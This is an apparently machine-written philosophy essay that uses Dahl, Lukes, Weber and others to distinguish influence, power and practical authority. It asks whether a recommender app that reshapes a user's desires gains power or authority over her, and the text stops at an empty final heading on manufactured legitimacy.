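# Influence, Power and Practical Authority, and Which of Them an AI System Gains by Reshaping Goals

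## How do influence, power and authority differ?

Influence is broader than power or authority. It is any causal effect, intended or not, that one agent has on what another believes, wants or does. Power over someone is the ability to affect that person's conduct, options, beliefs or desires, and an agent can have it without ever using it. Authority concerns a right to tell others what to do. Political philosophers since Hobbes and Locke in the seventeenth century have studied authority mainly in relation to the state, because a state can force people to comply and also claims that they ought to. The same distinctions apply to employers, doctors and coaches, and lately to software that selects what people see.

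One small example will hold them apart. Mara, a violinist, gets up at six and runs. Any of five histories could lie behind this:

(a) A friend's example inspired her.

(b) Her employer threatened to dismiss her if she did not run.

(c) Her doctor said that running would help her heart.

(d) The coach of a team she joined told her to run.

(e) An app chose what she saw until running was what she wanted.

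Mara would look the same to an onlooker in all five cases. All five involve some influence, and (a) involves only influence. The friend in (a) may not know that Mara noticed. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, describes a very similar case, in which he copies the gardening techniques of a neighbour he admires. He is not obeying her, since she has not told him to do anything.

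Case (b) is an exercise of power. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, describes handing his wallet to a thief at gunpoint. He grants that the thief has power over him but denies that the thief has a right to the money. He thinks taxes are different, and ordinary speech reflects this, since people talk of cheating the government but not of cheating a thief. Mara's employer is in the thief's position here, though employers usually are not. Owens (2026) points out in *Authority and Agreement* that most firms run on orders that staff feel obliged to follow, partly because watching everyone all the time would cost too much. An order to be at rehearsal by ten would be one of these. But what Mara does at six in the morning is presumably outside her job, so her employer has only the threat to rely on.

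Case (e) is goal-shaping, which means changing what an agent, human or machine, wants or is disposed to pursue. The case is simplified but plausible. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) lists unwanted changes in people's preferences among the downsides of relying on recommender systems, the software that picks posts, videos or products for each user. It also cites surveys in which users choose strategically what to consume, so people in Mara's position are not helpless. The app could have this effect without having been built to produce runners. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommender systems work from behaviour, which is a poor guide to second-order desires (what people want to want), since someone may watch a video only because it caught their eye. Mara might be delighted with her new desire or might, on reflection, wish it gone, and her viewing record could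 be the same in both cases.

The doctor and the coach are harder to place, because what each of them gives Mara is a reason.

### Reasons, causes and motives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration a person acts on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, and it need not favour the action or have figured in the person's thinking.

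Othello's killing of Desdemona shows how much normative, motivating and explanatory reasons can differ. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and his belief in it explains the killing. But she has not been unfaithful, so he has no normative reason to kill her (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever count in favour of murder). Iago caused the killing by manipulating Othello into this belief, without giving him any normative reason to kill her.

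When philosophers ask whether a command gives the person who receives it a reason to act, they mean a normative reason, which counts in favor of an action but usually doesn't settle whether to do it. For example, Mara has a reason to run because running is good for her heart. She also has a reason to stay in bed, since she has a concert tonight and needs the sleep, and this may outweigh her reason to run.

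A cause of an action, unlike a reason for it, need not count in its favor. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. The disposition moves his hand, yet he does not seem to act for a reason. If the app had left Mara with an urge like that, and she found herself on the pavement at six without seeing any point in it, the app would have given her only a cause of running. In case (e), however, Mara wants to run and can probably list the benefits.

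However, motivating reasons can also be causes, as Donald Davidson argued in 1963. A person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, and he thought the reason acted on was the one that caused the action. He also held that such reasons are mental states, each combining a desire and a belief, which is now a minority view. Neither claim affects the contrast that matters for authority, between what causes an action and what counts in favour of it.

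A motive is a state that moves a person, such as jealousy, ambition or fear, while a reason, in the sense used here, is the consideration to which that state responds. In case (b), Mara's motive is fear of losing her job, and her reason is that she will lose it if she stays in bed.

Philosophers disagree about whether changing someone's desires changes what she has reason to do. On a desire-based view, a fact is a reason for someone to act when it helps explain how the action would get her something she wants. Ronnie likes dancing and there will be dancing at the party, so Ronnie has a reason to go. If this view is right, whoever changes Mara's desires changes her reasons, and the app has given her a reason to run that she lacked in the spring. On a value-based view, reasons come from what is worth achieving. Running was always good for Mara's heart, so the app has at most got her to respond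 to a reason she already had, and perhaps added a little enjoyment.

### The doctor and the coach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) uses a doctor to introduce theoretical authority, the expertise of someone whose judgements are reasons for belief. A practical authority's directives (orders, rules or instructions meant to settle what someone should do) are reasons for action. Mara's doctor has theoretical authority, and her coach, if all is well, has practical authority.

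Theoretical authority is relative to the person who relies on it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts a definition on which an authority must be substantially better placed than a particular person in a particular field, and able and prepared to help that person, and the person must correctly believe this. A family doctor can be an authority on hearts for Mara but not for a cardiologist. The paper examines whether AI systems could qualify. Some accounts require an authority to have beliefs, which would make it harder for a machine to qualify, while others require only that an authority be better placed to supply reliable knowledge.

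David Enoch's work on how people give one another reasons helps show how the coach differs from the doctor. Brian Bix, reviewing it in the online law journal Jotwell, describes three ways of giving someone a reason. The first is to point out a reason that already exists, as Mara's doctor does. The second is to change the facts so that an existing reason applies. If a price rises, for example, a shopper who has reason to limit her spending now has reason to buy less. The employer's threat works this way, since Mara always had reason to do whatever would keep her job, and now that means running. The third is to seem to create a reason simply by asking or telling. Enoch's example in *Giving Practical Reasons* is a request to read a mediocre draft on a subject that does not interest you, which gives you a reason to read it when you had none before.

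Enoch concludes that even this last way is a special case of changing the facts. What sets it apart is that the speaker intends to give a reason, and the hearer recognises that intention and responds to it. A sceptic might reply that a blackmailer also wants his intentions recognised.

Advice aims at action as well as belief. Owens observes in *What Is the Problem with Authority?* that a patient who believes every word her doctor says, but is too frightened to go to the hospital, has not taken the doctor's advice. A patient can even be obliged to follow advice, for instance because she promised her insurer that she would. Even then, the doctor did not create the obligation by declaring it, and Owens calls talk of doctor's orders "a grumpy metaphor". Requests between friends are similar. If the friend in (a) had asked Mara to come along and keep her company, loyalty might have obliged Mara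 to go, but an instruction to go would have puzzled her.

The coach does issue instructions, and for Wolff, obedience is "doing what he tells you to do because he tells you to do it". In his example of a sinking ship, a passenger may follow the captain's orders only because everyone else is following them and confusion would be dangerous. That passenger would have followed another passenger for the same reason, and so conforms without obeying. Likewise, Mara isn't obeying the coach if she goes running at six because the team will be waiting on the corner, or because she has worked out for herself that her stamina is poor. If she obeys, her reason is content-independent, meaning that it comes from who required the run and how, not from the merits of running. If the coach changed the time to half past six, she would have the same reason to run then instead.

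A coach might get this standing from consent. Owens notes that consent seems to matter a good deal in sports clubs and orchestras, and Mara did join. Hershovitz (2010), in *The Role of Authority*, looks instead to people's roles, such as chef, teacher or parent, and holds that justifying authority means justifying the practices to which those roles belong. A few philosophers reject practical authority altogether. Heidi Hurd finds it incoherent and treats legitimate political authorities as experts on people's duties.

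### Three things people call authority

In ordinary speech, "authority" can mean a bare power to compel, as when people call an armed gang the only authority in a district. It can also mean de facto authority, where commands are generally obeyed because enough people think the commander has a right to give them. Or it can mean legitimate authority, which binds its subjects whatever they believe.

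Suppose Mara's coach is an impostor with a forged letter from the club. The runners obey him because they believe he is entitled to tell them what to do. He has de facto authority over them but, on most accounts, no legitimate authority. Wolff makes the same point about states. We can infer from the existence of de facto states that people believe in a right to rule, but all of those beliefs may be false.

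Some theorists tie authority more closely to power. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, Thomas Hobbes and the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought that de facto authority needs no belief in a right, only the capacity to keep order and secure obedience with commands backed by sanctions. Hobbes added that any body able to do this deserves to be obeyed, which makes all de facto authority legitimate. Most later theorists have kept the two separate, and with good reason, because otherwise nobody could say what is wrong with the impostor. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, argues that instructions are authoritative only if they are backed by a threat of sanctions and come from personal, rational beings. An app is unlikely to meet the second condition.

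Writing about AI often uses "authority" more loosely. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that AI systems may acquire an "informal" authority because users believe them to be more competent. Believing that a system is competent gives users a reason to trust its judgement, but it has de facto authority only if they believe it has a right to be obeyed. Mara could think that a chatbot knows more about hearts than her doctor does without thinking that she has a duty to obey it.

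The German sociologist Max Weber used the word "legitimate" to describe what people believe. In *Politics as a Vocation*, he writes of the state's "legitimate (i.e. considered to be legitimate) violence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* reports that, on the usual reading, his account leaves out normative criteria entirely. Weber's "legitimate authority" is therefore roughly what philosophers call de facto authority. The impostor's authority could be legitimate in Weber's sense for as long as the runners believed it was.

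Philosophers who use "political authority" normatively may mean any of three things. A liberty to rule is a moral justification for issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to comply. A normative power to impose duties is the ability to create new duties for people by issuing directives. For example, when a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it. A right to rule combines that liberty and power with a claim against the subjects, who owe their compliance to the ruler.

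A justified military occupation shows why the differences matter. The occupying army may be right to coerce the inhabitants, and they may be equally right to try to escape, so the army has a liberty to rule but no power to bind anyone. The same distinctions apply to the coach, who might be permitted to drop Mara from the squad for missing a run even if she never had a duty to turn up. If she did have that duty, she might owe it to her teammates rather than to the coach.

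The app in case (e) changed Mara more deeply than her employer did, since the employer left her wishing she could stay in bed. Yet the app gave her no orders, threats or advice, and she has no sense of obeying anyone. What, then, has the app's maker gained over her?

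## Is changing what someone wants a form of power?

Power *to* is an ability to get things done. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar gives the example of generative AI, which gives people with little artistic skill the power to make attractive pictures. Power *over* is a relation between one agent and another. The maker of Mara's app has plenty of power to do things with software, but it is less obvious whether it has power over Mara. Political scientists worked out the main accounts of power by studying disputes with a winner and a loser, and Mara does not feel that she has lost anything.

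### Dahl's measure

Robert Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A man who stands on a street corner and commands the traffic to keep to the right has no power over the drivers, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers.

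Dahl turned this idea into a measure. Let w be something that A might do and x a response from B. The amount of A's power, M, is then:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl calculated M for an imaginary student, Jones, who has a 0.01 probability of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the probability rises to 0.99, so M is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. For Mara's employer, suppose the probability that she runs is 0.9 if the employer threatens her job and 0.2 if it does not. Then M is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7.

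M is zero when A makes no difference, and negative when A makes B less likely to do x, as when a father's requests that his son mow the lawn always send the son off swimming. The father doesn't intend this, but M does not depend on what A intends or whether B minds. If x is a desire, the same calculation works for the app. M is then the chance that Mara comes to want to run when the app fills her screen with runners, minus the chance that she would have come to want it anyway.

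M leaves out power that nobody uses. If Mara guesses what her employer wants and starts running before anyone threatens her, her chance of running without a threat also becomes 0.9. M then falls to zero, though she is if anything more in the employer's power than before. M also leaves out cost. In the original example, it is 0.7 whether the employer could replace Mara tomorrow or would have to cancel the season without her. The economist John Harsanyi later amended the definition to include opportunity costs. Finally, M covers only running at six, and the employer may have no power over other things Mara does, such as how she votes.

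Dahl called this last limit scope. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought it was impossible to say which of them had more power, because there is no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale.

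Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions followed their votes. A senator who influenced no one, but always guessed which side would win and joined it, would have ranked first. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and it applies to recommender systems as well. If the app had only predicted that Mara was about to take up running, and shown her running videos for that reason, its record would look much like that of an app that had made her a runner.

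### Keeping a question off the agenda

Lukes (2005), in *Power*, recounts how Dahl later studied New Haven, Connecticut, by recording whose proposals succeeded and whose failed in urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. Different people prevailed in each area, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that power has a second face. Someone who keeps a complaint from reaching the council has exercised power, but a researcher who counts victories in the council will miss it. If the players in Mara's orchestra want limits on dismissal and the manager keeps the subject out of every meeting, the manager never has to win a vote on it. Bachrach and Baratz called moves like this "nondecisions".

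Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, objected that countless things fail to happen in any town, and asked how an outsider could pick out the ones that matter. One answer is to compare places. Lukes describes Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring Indiana cities with equal pollution and similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Crenson's explanation was roughly that US Steel dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had several steel firms. Two cities are a small sample, but comparing them provides what Polsby said was missing, a reason to think that something would otherwise have happened.

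Debnam (1975) made a different complaint in *Nondecisions and Power*, arguing that the term "nondecision" conflates covert control by somebody with a general bias in how a system works. The difference is important for software because a ranking system might favour cheerful videos over gloomy ones for years without anyone having chosen that. The makers of cheerful videos would benefit without having power over any viewer.

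### Why people go along

In a second paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) sorted cases by why a person complies. They imagined a sentry who levels his gun at a man in uniform and orders him to halt. If the man halts because he fears the gun, the sentry has exercised power. If the man is a trained soldier who halts because he accepts that soldiers obey sentries, the gun is irrelevant and the relation is one of authority. If the man is a saboteur who rushes the gate and the sentry kills him, the sentry has used force, because he never got the man to comply. Bachrach and Baratz even argued that a man who ignores the order because he wants to die has power over the sentry, who faces disgrace and prison if he doesn't shoot.

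Their fullest example is a Southern town where white residents respond to a federal court's order to desegregate.

| Term in Bachrach and Baratz | What explains the response | Who responds this way |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fear of a severe penalty | Officials who could face contempt charges, businessmen who fear a boycott |
| Authority | The order seems reasonable, in its substance or in how the court reached it | Moderates |
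| Influence | Respect for others who comply, with no threat | People anxious about their standing |
| Manipulation | Drifting with the new mood, with little or no awareness of complying | Most of the town |
| Force | Refusal, followed by the penalty itself | A defiant official in jail |

Bachrach and Baratz use "influence" for much less than any causal effect, and "power" only for threats that work. Their "authority" covers two different kinds of compliance. A moderate who complies with a desegregation order because she already favoured desegregation is not obeying the court in Wolff's sense, since she would have thought the same if a newspaper had proposed it. Only the moderates who disliked the order but accepted the court's procedure have a content-independent reason to comply. But Bachrach and Baratz are surely right that the same act can come from fear in one person and acceptance in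 another, and that an observer has to find out which.

Bachrach and Baratz held that authority requires at least the possibility of a reasoned defence. The person who complies need not hear the reasons but must believe that there are some. Hannah Arendt placed authority further from reasoning. In *Between Past and Future* (1961), she argued that a commander who uses force has already lost authority, and that one who argues has set it aside, because argument treats the other person as an equal. In her account, commander and subject share a hierarchy that both recognise as right and in which each has a settled place. She was describing one historical form of authority, which had lasted for centuries in the West but which she thought had vanished.

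This seems too strict for a running team. Mara's coach could explain why the run is at six, and the runners could understand the explanation and still think it was up to the coach to set the time. But Arendt's contrast does show how little the app resembles a coach, since Mara recognises no hierarchy that places the app above her.

Lukes reports that Arendt had an unusual view of power, as the human ability to act in concert. On this view, power belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up, and tyranny is the least powerful form of government. Lukes objects that she is describing "power to" and overlooks "power over", which is what most people who study power want to understand. He grants that people can achieve things together, but thinks we can say so and still use the word "power" for power over others.

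Manipulation fits Mara best of the five headings in the table, if the app hid what it was doing. But Bachrach and Baratz use the category inconsistently. In their main discussion they treat manipulation as a kind of force that involves a conflict of values, but when they classify the people of the Southern town, they say it involves no such conflict. They seem to have been unsure how to classify a person who has been moved without ever objecting.

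### Lukes's third dimension

Steven Lukes thought that such a person could be the clearest case. In a 1974 essay, reprinted in the 2005 book, he argued that Dahl and Dahl's critics had made the same mistake. Both looked for conflict, a habit Lukes traced to Weber, who defined power as getting one's way despite resistance. Conflict is good evidence of power because it shows what B would otherwise have done. If Mara says she wants to stay in bed and then runs, we can tell that she would otherwise have stayed in bed. But the absence of conflict doesn't show that power is absent. Besides getting B to act against B's wishes, A can shape what B wants, and Lukes asked whether it was not the supreme exercise of power to secure compliance by controlling people's "thoughts and desires".

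Lukes called shaping what people want the third dimension of power, alongside winning open disputes and controlling the agenda. It can work through control of information, through the mass media and through ordinary upbringing, without anything like brainwashing. Lukes adds that people may accept their position because they cannot imagine another. Dahl had already observed in his study of New Haven that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them, but he could not use the observation because his method counted who won disputes.

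Where there is no conflict, a researcher has to find the comparison elsewhere. To establish that the app gave Mara her desire, the researcher has to show that she would not have had it otherwise, and how the app produced it. This is very hard for a religion or a social class. It may be easier for an app, since its maker can show runners to some users and not to others and compare the results. Lazar describes advertisers testing the wording of advertisements this way, on large populations who do not know that they are test subjects.

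### Whose interests?

In 1974 Lukes defined A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He appealed to B's "real interests" rather than B's wants, since A may have produced those wants. Critics asked who was to decide what B's real interests were. Polsby had already complained that analysts who assign interests to a social class can attribute any disagreement to "false class consciousness", and that no evidence could then prove them wrong.

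Lukes answered that B is the final judge of B's real interests, which are what B would choose under "relative autonomy", and in particular when free of A's power. Ted Benton objected that this still leaves the judgment to an observer, who has to say what B would choose in conditions that may never exist.

Mara's case shows the trouble. Suppose she deletes the app for a month and still wants to run. Perhaps running is in her interests, or perhaps the app's effect is slow to wear off. By then she may also have joined a running club, whose members have also been influencing her. Benton worried both about how much of A's power has to be removed and about pressure from third parties. He added that if we imagine away enough of a person's upbringing, it is hard to see how the chooser could still be the same person.

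By 2005 Lukes was calling his old definition a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because people can be powerful by advancing others' interests. He also denied that there is any canonical list of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher is trying to explain, and the researcher has to defend the choice. The steelworkers of Gary, for example, had to trade clean air against jobs. On one approach, their real interest was in having both, which would have required pollution controls across the United States.

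Lukes's best evidence comes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. Lukes thinks this is some evidence of what the women's interests had been all along, provided someone can show that no third party was pressing them to change. He also kept the idea of false consciousness, but now used it to mean only that some people have the power to mislead others, for example through censorship or by making what could be changed look natural. He added that this power is only ever partly effective.

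This reply is reasonable, but it may leave some questions about harm without an answer. Suppose that Mara has become fitter but plays worse in the evenings because she is tired. Two researchers with different purposes could disagree about whether the app has worked against her interests, and there might be no fact that settles it. They could still agree about whether the app's maker has power over her. If the definition of power doesn't require harm to interests, the objection counts against confident claims that the power is harmful, but not against the claim that changing what people want is a form of power.

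### Three routes and three measures

Lazar starts from an idea of "power over" much like Dahl's and distinguishes three ways Alice might exercise it over Bob. She can affect his interests directly, for instance by breaking his arm. She can change his options by threatening to break his arm unless he reveals his firm's secrets, so that he can no longer both keep quiet and stay unhurt. Or she can change his beliefs and desires, perhaps by showing him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society.

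Lukes was torn about whether rational persuasion, such as sharing evidence, is an exercise of power. It does cause people to do what they would not otherwise have done, but if Bob accepts Alice's reasons for himself, one could also say that he was moved by the reasons rather than by Alice. Lukes saw no way to resolve this. On the broad definition of "power over", Lazar's answer is right, and Mara's doctor has some power over her too. Using the word "power" in this sense does not imply that the doctor did anything wrong.

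Software can exert power in any of these ways. A bank that uses it to decide on loans affects applicants' interests. Meta changed people's options when it put a four-foot boundary around each user's figure in its virtual world, so that nobody could invade anyone else's space. Search engines and recommender systems affect beliefs and desires, and Lazar points out that the firms behind them cannot avoid this, since they have to rank something first.

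He proposes judging how much power A has by its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and robust A's effects on B are. Here he goes beyond M, which would be the same for a threat to Mara's life as for a threat to her parking space if both got her out of bed equally often. Scope is how much of B's life A can affect. Concentration is how many people A has power over, taking into account the degree and scope in each case.

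Power can be low in degree but highly concentrated. Suppose the app raises each user's chance of running by just 0.01. By Dahl's measure, the employer has seventy times as much power over whether Mara runs. But if ten million people use the app, its maker can expect 100,000 extra runners, whereas the employer can threaten only one violinist. Lazar makes a similar point about an evenly divided electorate, where someone who could shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent might decide the result, though no individual voter would have much to complain about.

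### Reliably and at will

All this suggests a test for power over what someone wants: can A produce the change reliably and at will?

"At will" reflects a point that Lukes takes from Aristotle and the philosopher Anthony Kenny, that human powers are typically ones we can choose to use or not. "Reliably" excludes luck. Some rational choice theorists have argued that separating power from luck makes a large difference to who counts as powerful. *Power and Luck* (2012), which Lukes co-wrote, examines this claim. Having resources is not enough to pass the test either. Lukes observes that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam but found that this was not the same as having power. Likewise, a firm with brilliant engineers and a billion users may be unable to make anyone want anything in particular.

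The friend whose example inspired Mara fails the test because she had an effect only once, without knowing it, and could probably not repeat it. Mara's employer passes the test for Mara's conduct but not for her desires, since Mara still wants to stay in bed.

Whether the app's maker passes the test depends on facts that Mara cannot see. It passes if it could as easily have turned its users towards chess and can count on a fair number of them to follow, even if it has never tried. If it only set out to keep people watching, and some of them became runners through an accident that nobody at the firm noticed or could repeat, then it had influence over what Mara wants but not power. It may well have had power over how long she spent on her phone. The test is stricter here than Lukes would like, since he allows that groups and institutions can exercise power without being aware of it. But without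 some such condition, the friend would have power over Mara as well.

An effect can be reliable without being certain in each case. If a maker knows that about one user in a hundred will take up running, but cannot tell whether Mara will, it has considerable power over its users as a group and very little over her. It is a separate question whether the software itself could hold such power, though Lazar thinks some systems already do.

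Someone can pass the test without having a right to use their power. Wolff's thief, for example, can reliably make people hand over their wallets at will. Good results don't establish that right either, because Lazar asks how power is used and who is using it, as well as what it is for. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted to use phones to help trace the contacts of infected people. Google and Apple controlled the phones' software, and they chose a design that protected privacy but could not add to the work of human contact tracers. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar still finds it hard to believe that the decision was theirs to make and not the public health authorities'. The maker of Mara's app may also have done her good, and she may be grateful, but her gratitude is questionable evidence if it rests on a desire that the app gave her.

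## What did Weber mean by legitimate domination?

The app's maker never told Mara to do anything, and Max Weber would have considered this the most important fact about the case. In his treatise *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, he concentrated on the kind of power in which somebody gives orders and other people carry them out.

### Power, domination and obedience

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined power (Macht) as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He defined domination (Herrschaft) as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content, and discipline as the probability that they will obey promptly and automatically, out of habit.

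Weber also uses "obedience" in a special sense. Someone who obeys acts as if she had adopted the content of the command for its own sake, but she does so only because of her formal relation to whoever gave it, whatever she thinks of its merits. Mara obeys in this sense when she bows a passage the way the conductor wants, although she thinks it sounds worse. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later put a similar idea at the centre of his account of commands.

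"Probability" translates Weber's word *Chance*. Anter points out in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber* that defining power as a probability makes it a matter of degree, which researchers could in principle measure. Each of Weber's definitions involves only one probability, unlike Dahl's M. But a high probability that people will do what someone commands is not enough for domination. Drivers will almost certainly do what Dahl's man on the street corner commands, but he does not dominate them, because they are not obeying him.

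Weber dropped the concept of power soon after defining it. Weber (1921), in *Grundriss der Sozialökonomik, III. Abteilung, Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, called power "soziologisch amorph", or sociologically shapeless, because any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances can put someone in a position to get his way. (The 1947 English translation by A. M. Henderson and Talcott Parsons has the blander "highly comprehensive".) Strength, money, charm and a rival's bad luck would all count, and it is hard to say anything general about them. A sociologist studying commands can at least ask who gives them, who carries them out and why.

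Anter thinks this was an unfortunate decision, because Weber could have sorted power into types, as he did with domination and as the sociologist Heinrich Popitz eventually did with power. Maurer and Lau (2021), in *Herrschaft und Macht*, retell one of Popitz's examples, about an Allied prison camp after the Second World War. A few prisoners built a stove and controlled who could use it. They handed out favours to recruit helpers, and then helpers for the helpers, until the camp had a ruling group that nobody questioned any more. The stove's owners could have gone a long way without giving an order, and until they gave one they would have had power in Weber's sense but no domination.

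### Translating Herrschaft

Translators have never agreed on an English word for Weber's term Herrschaft. Parsons used "imperative control" for the general idea and "authority" for the legitimate kind. Adair-Toteff (2020), in *Max Weber's Economic Sociology*, traces the standard translation, "domination", to Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills. Keith Tribe, whose translation appeared in 2019, objected that "domination" suggests force and chose "rule". Adair-Toteff thinks "rule" also hints at force and prefers "authority". Anter uses "rulership".

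Whether Herrschaft is translated as "authority" or "domination" affects which examples seem natural. Weber mentions a Bedouin chief who levies payments from every caravan that passes his stronghold. The travellers belong to no group he leads, and they pay because his followers would otherwise make them. Weber counts this as Herrschaft, though few people would call it authority. "Domination" sounds too coercive, since Weber also applies Herrschaft to employers whose workers have freely signed a contract. Republican philosophers now use "domination" to mean exposure to somebody's arbitrary power, which is not what Weber meant either.

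The chief also shows that domination is broader than de facto authority, because the travellers need not think he has any right to their money. This example is hard to reconcile with Anter's view that rulership, unlike power, depends on the consent of the ruled. Weber himself required only some minimum of willingness to obey, which could come from conviction or self-interest. Mara's employer in case (b), who relies on a threat, is in much the same position as the chief.

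### The bank

Weber's early drafts used Herrschaft more broadly than he did later. He started from two fundamentally different types, domination through a constellation of interests and domination through authority (Hanke 2005). In the first, people pursue their own advantage and end up doing what the strongest party wants, because their situation leaves them no better option. Weber later used the word only for the second.

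Weber used banks to explain the difference. In the older version, as Anter recounts it, a large bank dominates the credit market and can dictate the terms of its loans. The bank's position is even more comfortable if its directors join the supervisory board of a company that wants to borrow, because it can then give orders to the company's executives through the board.

In the later version, a big bank can force other banks into a cartel that fixes their terms of business. Weber says this becomes domination only if the big bank's managers give the others instructions, claim obedience simply because they are instructions, can expect to get it, and check that the instructions have been carried out. Parsons's translation adds that the banks obey "regardless of particular content", a phrase that is not in the German but makes Weber's meaning clearer.

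Suppose a big bank will lend to a small one only at seven per cent. The small bank accepts because it needs the money. If another lender offered six per cent, it would switch, and nobody would call that disobedience. Now suppose the big bank's managers write on Monday telling the small bank to close a branch, and on Thursday telling it to keep the branch open. The small bank's managers comply both times because of who sent the letters. They treat the letters as content-independent reasons, meaning reasons to comply whatever the instruction is, and the loan offer gave them no reason of that kind.

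The loan might still have affected the small bank more than the letters did. Anter describes rulership as an increased form of power, but he also quotes an early draft in which Weber called it a "special case" of power. Weber's description seems safer, because a monopolist who can ruin a firm without giving it an order has more power than a chess club secretary who gives orders every week.

Weber treated the monopolist's economic power like other kinds of superiority that give someone "influence" over others, such as erotic attraction or skill in sport or discussion. He did not count any of these as authority. A woman who wins every argument at dinner may change her friends' minds, but they have not obeyed her. A legal claim isn't enough to give someone authority either. A worker can ask a court to make her employer pay her wages, but this does not make her the employer's master. The employer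 has domination over her because he issues rules and instructions about how she is to work.

Weber admitted that real cases shade into one another. There are many steps between owing money and being a slave to one's creditor, and a fashionable salon can come close to ruling the people who attend it. He thought this made clear concepts more necessary. They are useful for understanding online businesses. When a search engine changes how it ranks results, a shop that depends on it may rewrite its whole website within a week. Nobody has ordered the shop to do this, just as nobody gave orders to the small bank that needed a loan.

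### Why people obey

People obey for many reasons, including habit, affection, ideals and calculation. Weber thought that none of these was a reliable basis for domination, even in combination. Domination is relatively unstable, for example, when a staff serves its chief only for pay. Normally it also rests on what he called belief in legitimacy, which he observed that every system of domination tries to create and cultivate.

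Not everyone has to believe the ruler is legitimate. Some people fake loyalty for their own benefit, and others submit because they are weak and see no alternative. For Weber it was enough that people treated the ruler's claim to legitimacy as valid to a significant degree, and that this strengthened the ruler's position. A ruler with a devoted bodyguard and helpless subjects may not even claim legitimacy to the subjects. But he still needs some legitimacy in the bodyguard's eyes, and Weber thought the basis of that legitimacy did much to shape the whole system.

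### Three kinds of claim

Weber distinguished three "pure types" of legitimate domination by what people believe about the person giving the orders. Legal domination rests on the belief that the rules were properly enacted and that the people those rules put in charge have a right to command. Traditional domination rests on the belief that long-standing customs and the position of whoever holds power under them are sacred. Charismatic domination rests on devotion to one person's exceptional holiness, heroism or example.

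Under legal domination, people obey an impersonal order. They obey an official only within the limits of his office. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber says the official is himself subject to that order when he gives commands. A tax inspector can demand Mara's receipts, but if he tells her to go running, she owes him no obedience, though she still owes it to the tax office. The system would presumably fail only if enough people stopped believing in its rules. Weber noted that the civil service usually goes on working much as before after a revolution or under enemy occupation.

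Weber also thought that a trained official was more likely to get his way in the long run than the nonspecialist cabinet minister above him. In Weber's terms, the official has a good deal of power over the minister even though the minister has domination over the official.

A traditional chief commands personal loyalty. Custom determines some of his orders, and he decides the others as he pleases. Weber says that a chief who oversteps custom undermines people's acceptance of his legitimacy. When his subjects resist, they accuse him of breaking with tradition but don't challenge the system itself. He cannot openly make new laws, so he has to present them as old ones that have just been discovered. An elder without an administrative staff depends on other people's willingness to respect him. A chief who acquires slaves or mercenaries can go much further beyond custom, and Weber calls the extreme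 case "Sultanism".

The word "charisma" comes from early Christianity, where it meant a gift of grace. Weber used it for any quality that leads followers to treat someone as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. The person doesn't need to have these powers to meet the definition. Weber's examples include shamans, war heroes and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a very sophisticated swindler.

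Charismatic leaders have to keep proving themselves, because they are likely to lose their authority if they go without success for long, and above all if their followers do not benefit. In China, droughts and floods counted as signs that the emperor lacked the required virtue, and could force him to do public penance or even abdicate. According to Anter, the constant pressure of everyday life also tends to turn charismatic rule into tradition or law.

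Charisma is the type of legitimate domination that most resembles goal-shaping. Weber wrote that it can change people from within and give them a completely new attitude to the world. Traditional and legal domination can shape people too, and he pointed out that the authority of parents and schools forms the character of the young. But a charismatic leader does more than change what his followers want, because they also believe they have a duty to recognise him. Weber wrote that no prophet ever thought his gift depended on what the masses made of him. A singer, by contrast, may get thousands of teenagers to dress like her without anyone thinking they owe it to her.

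Real cases usually mix the three types. Mara's coach might hold her position under the club's rules, come from a family that has always trained the team, and be famous for once winning a marathon in a snowstorm. If the team then lost ten races in a row, the runners might lose their awe of her but still turn up at six. Weber also didn't think that societies pass through the three types in order. Anter quotes him as saying that they appear together in the most varied combinations.

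### Can a regime manufacture its own legitimacy?

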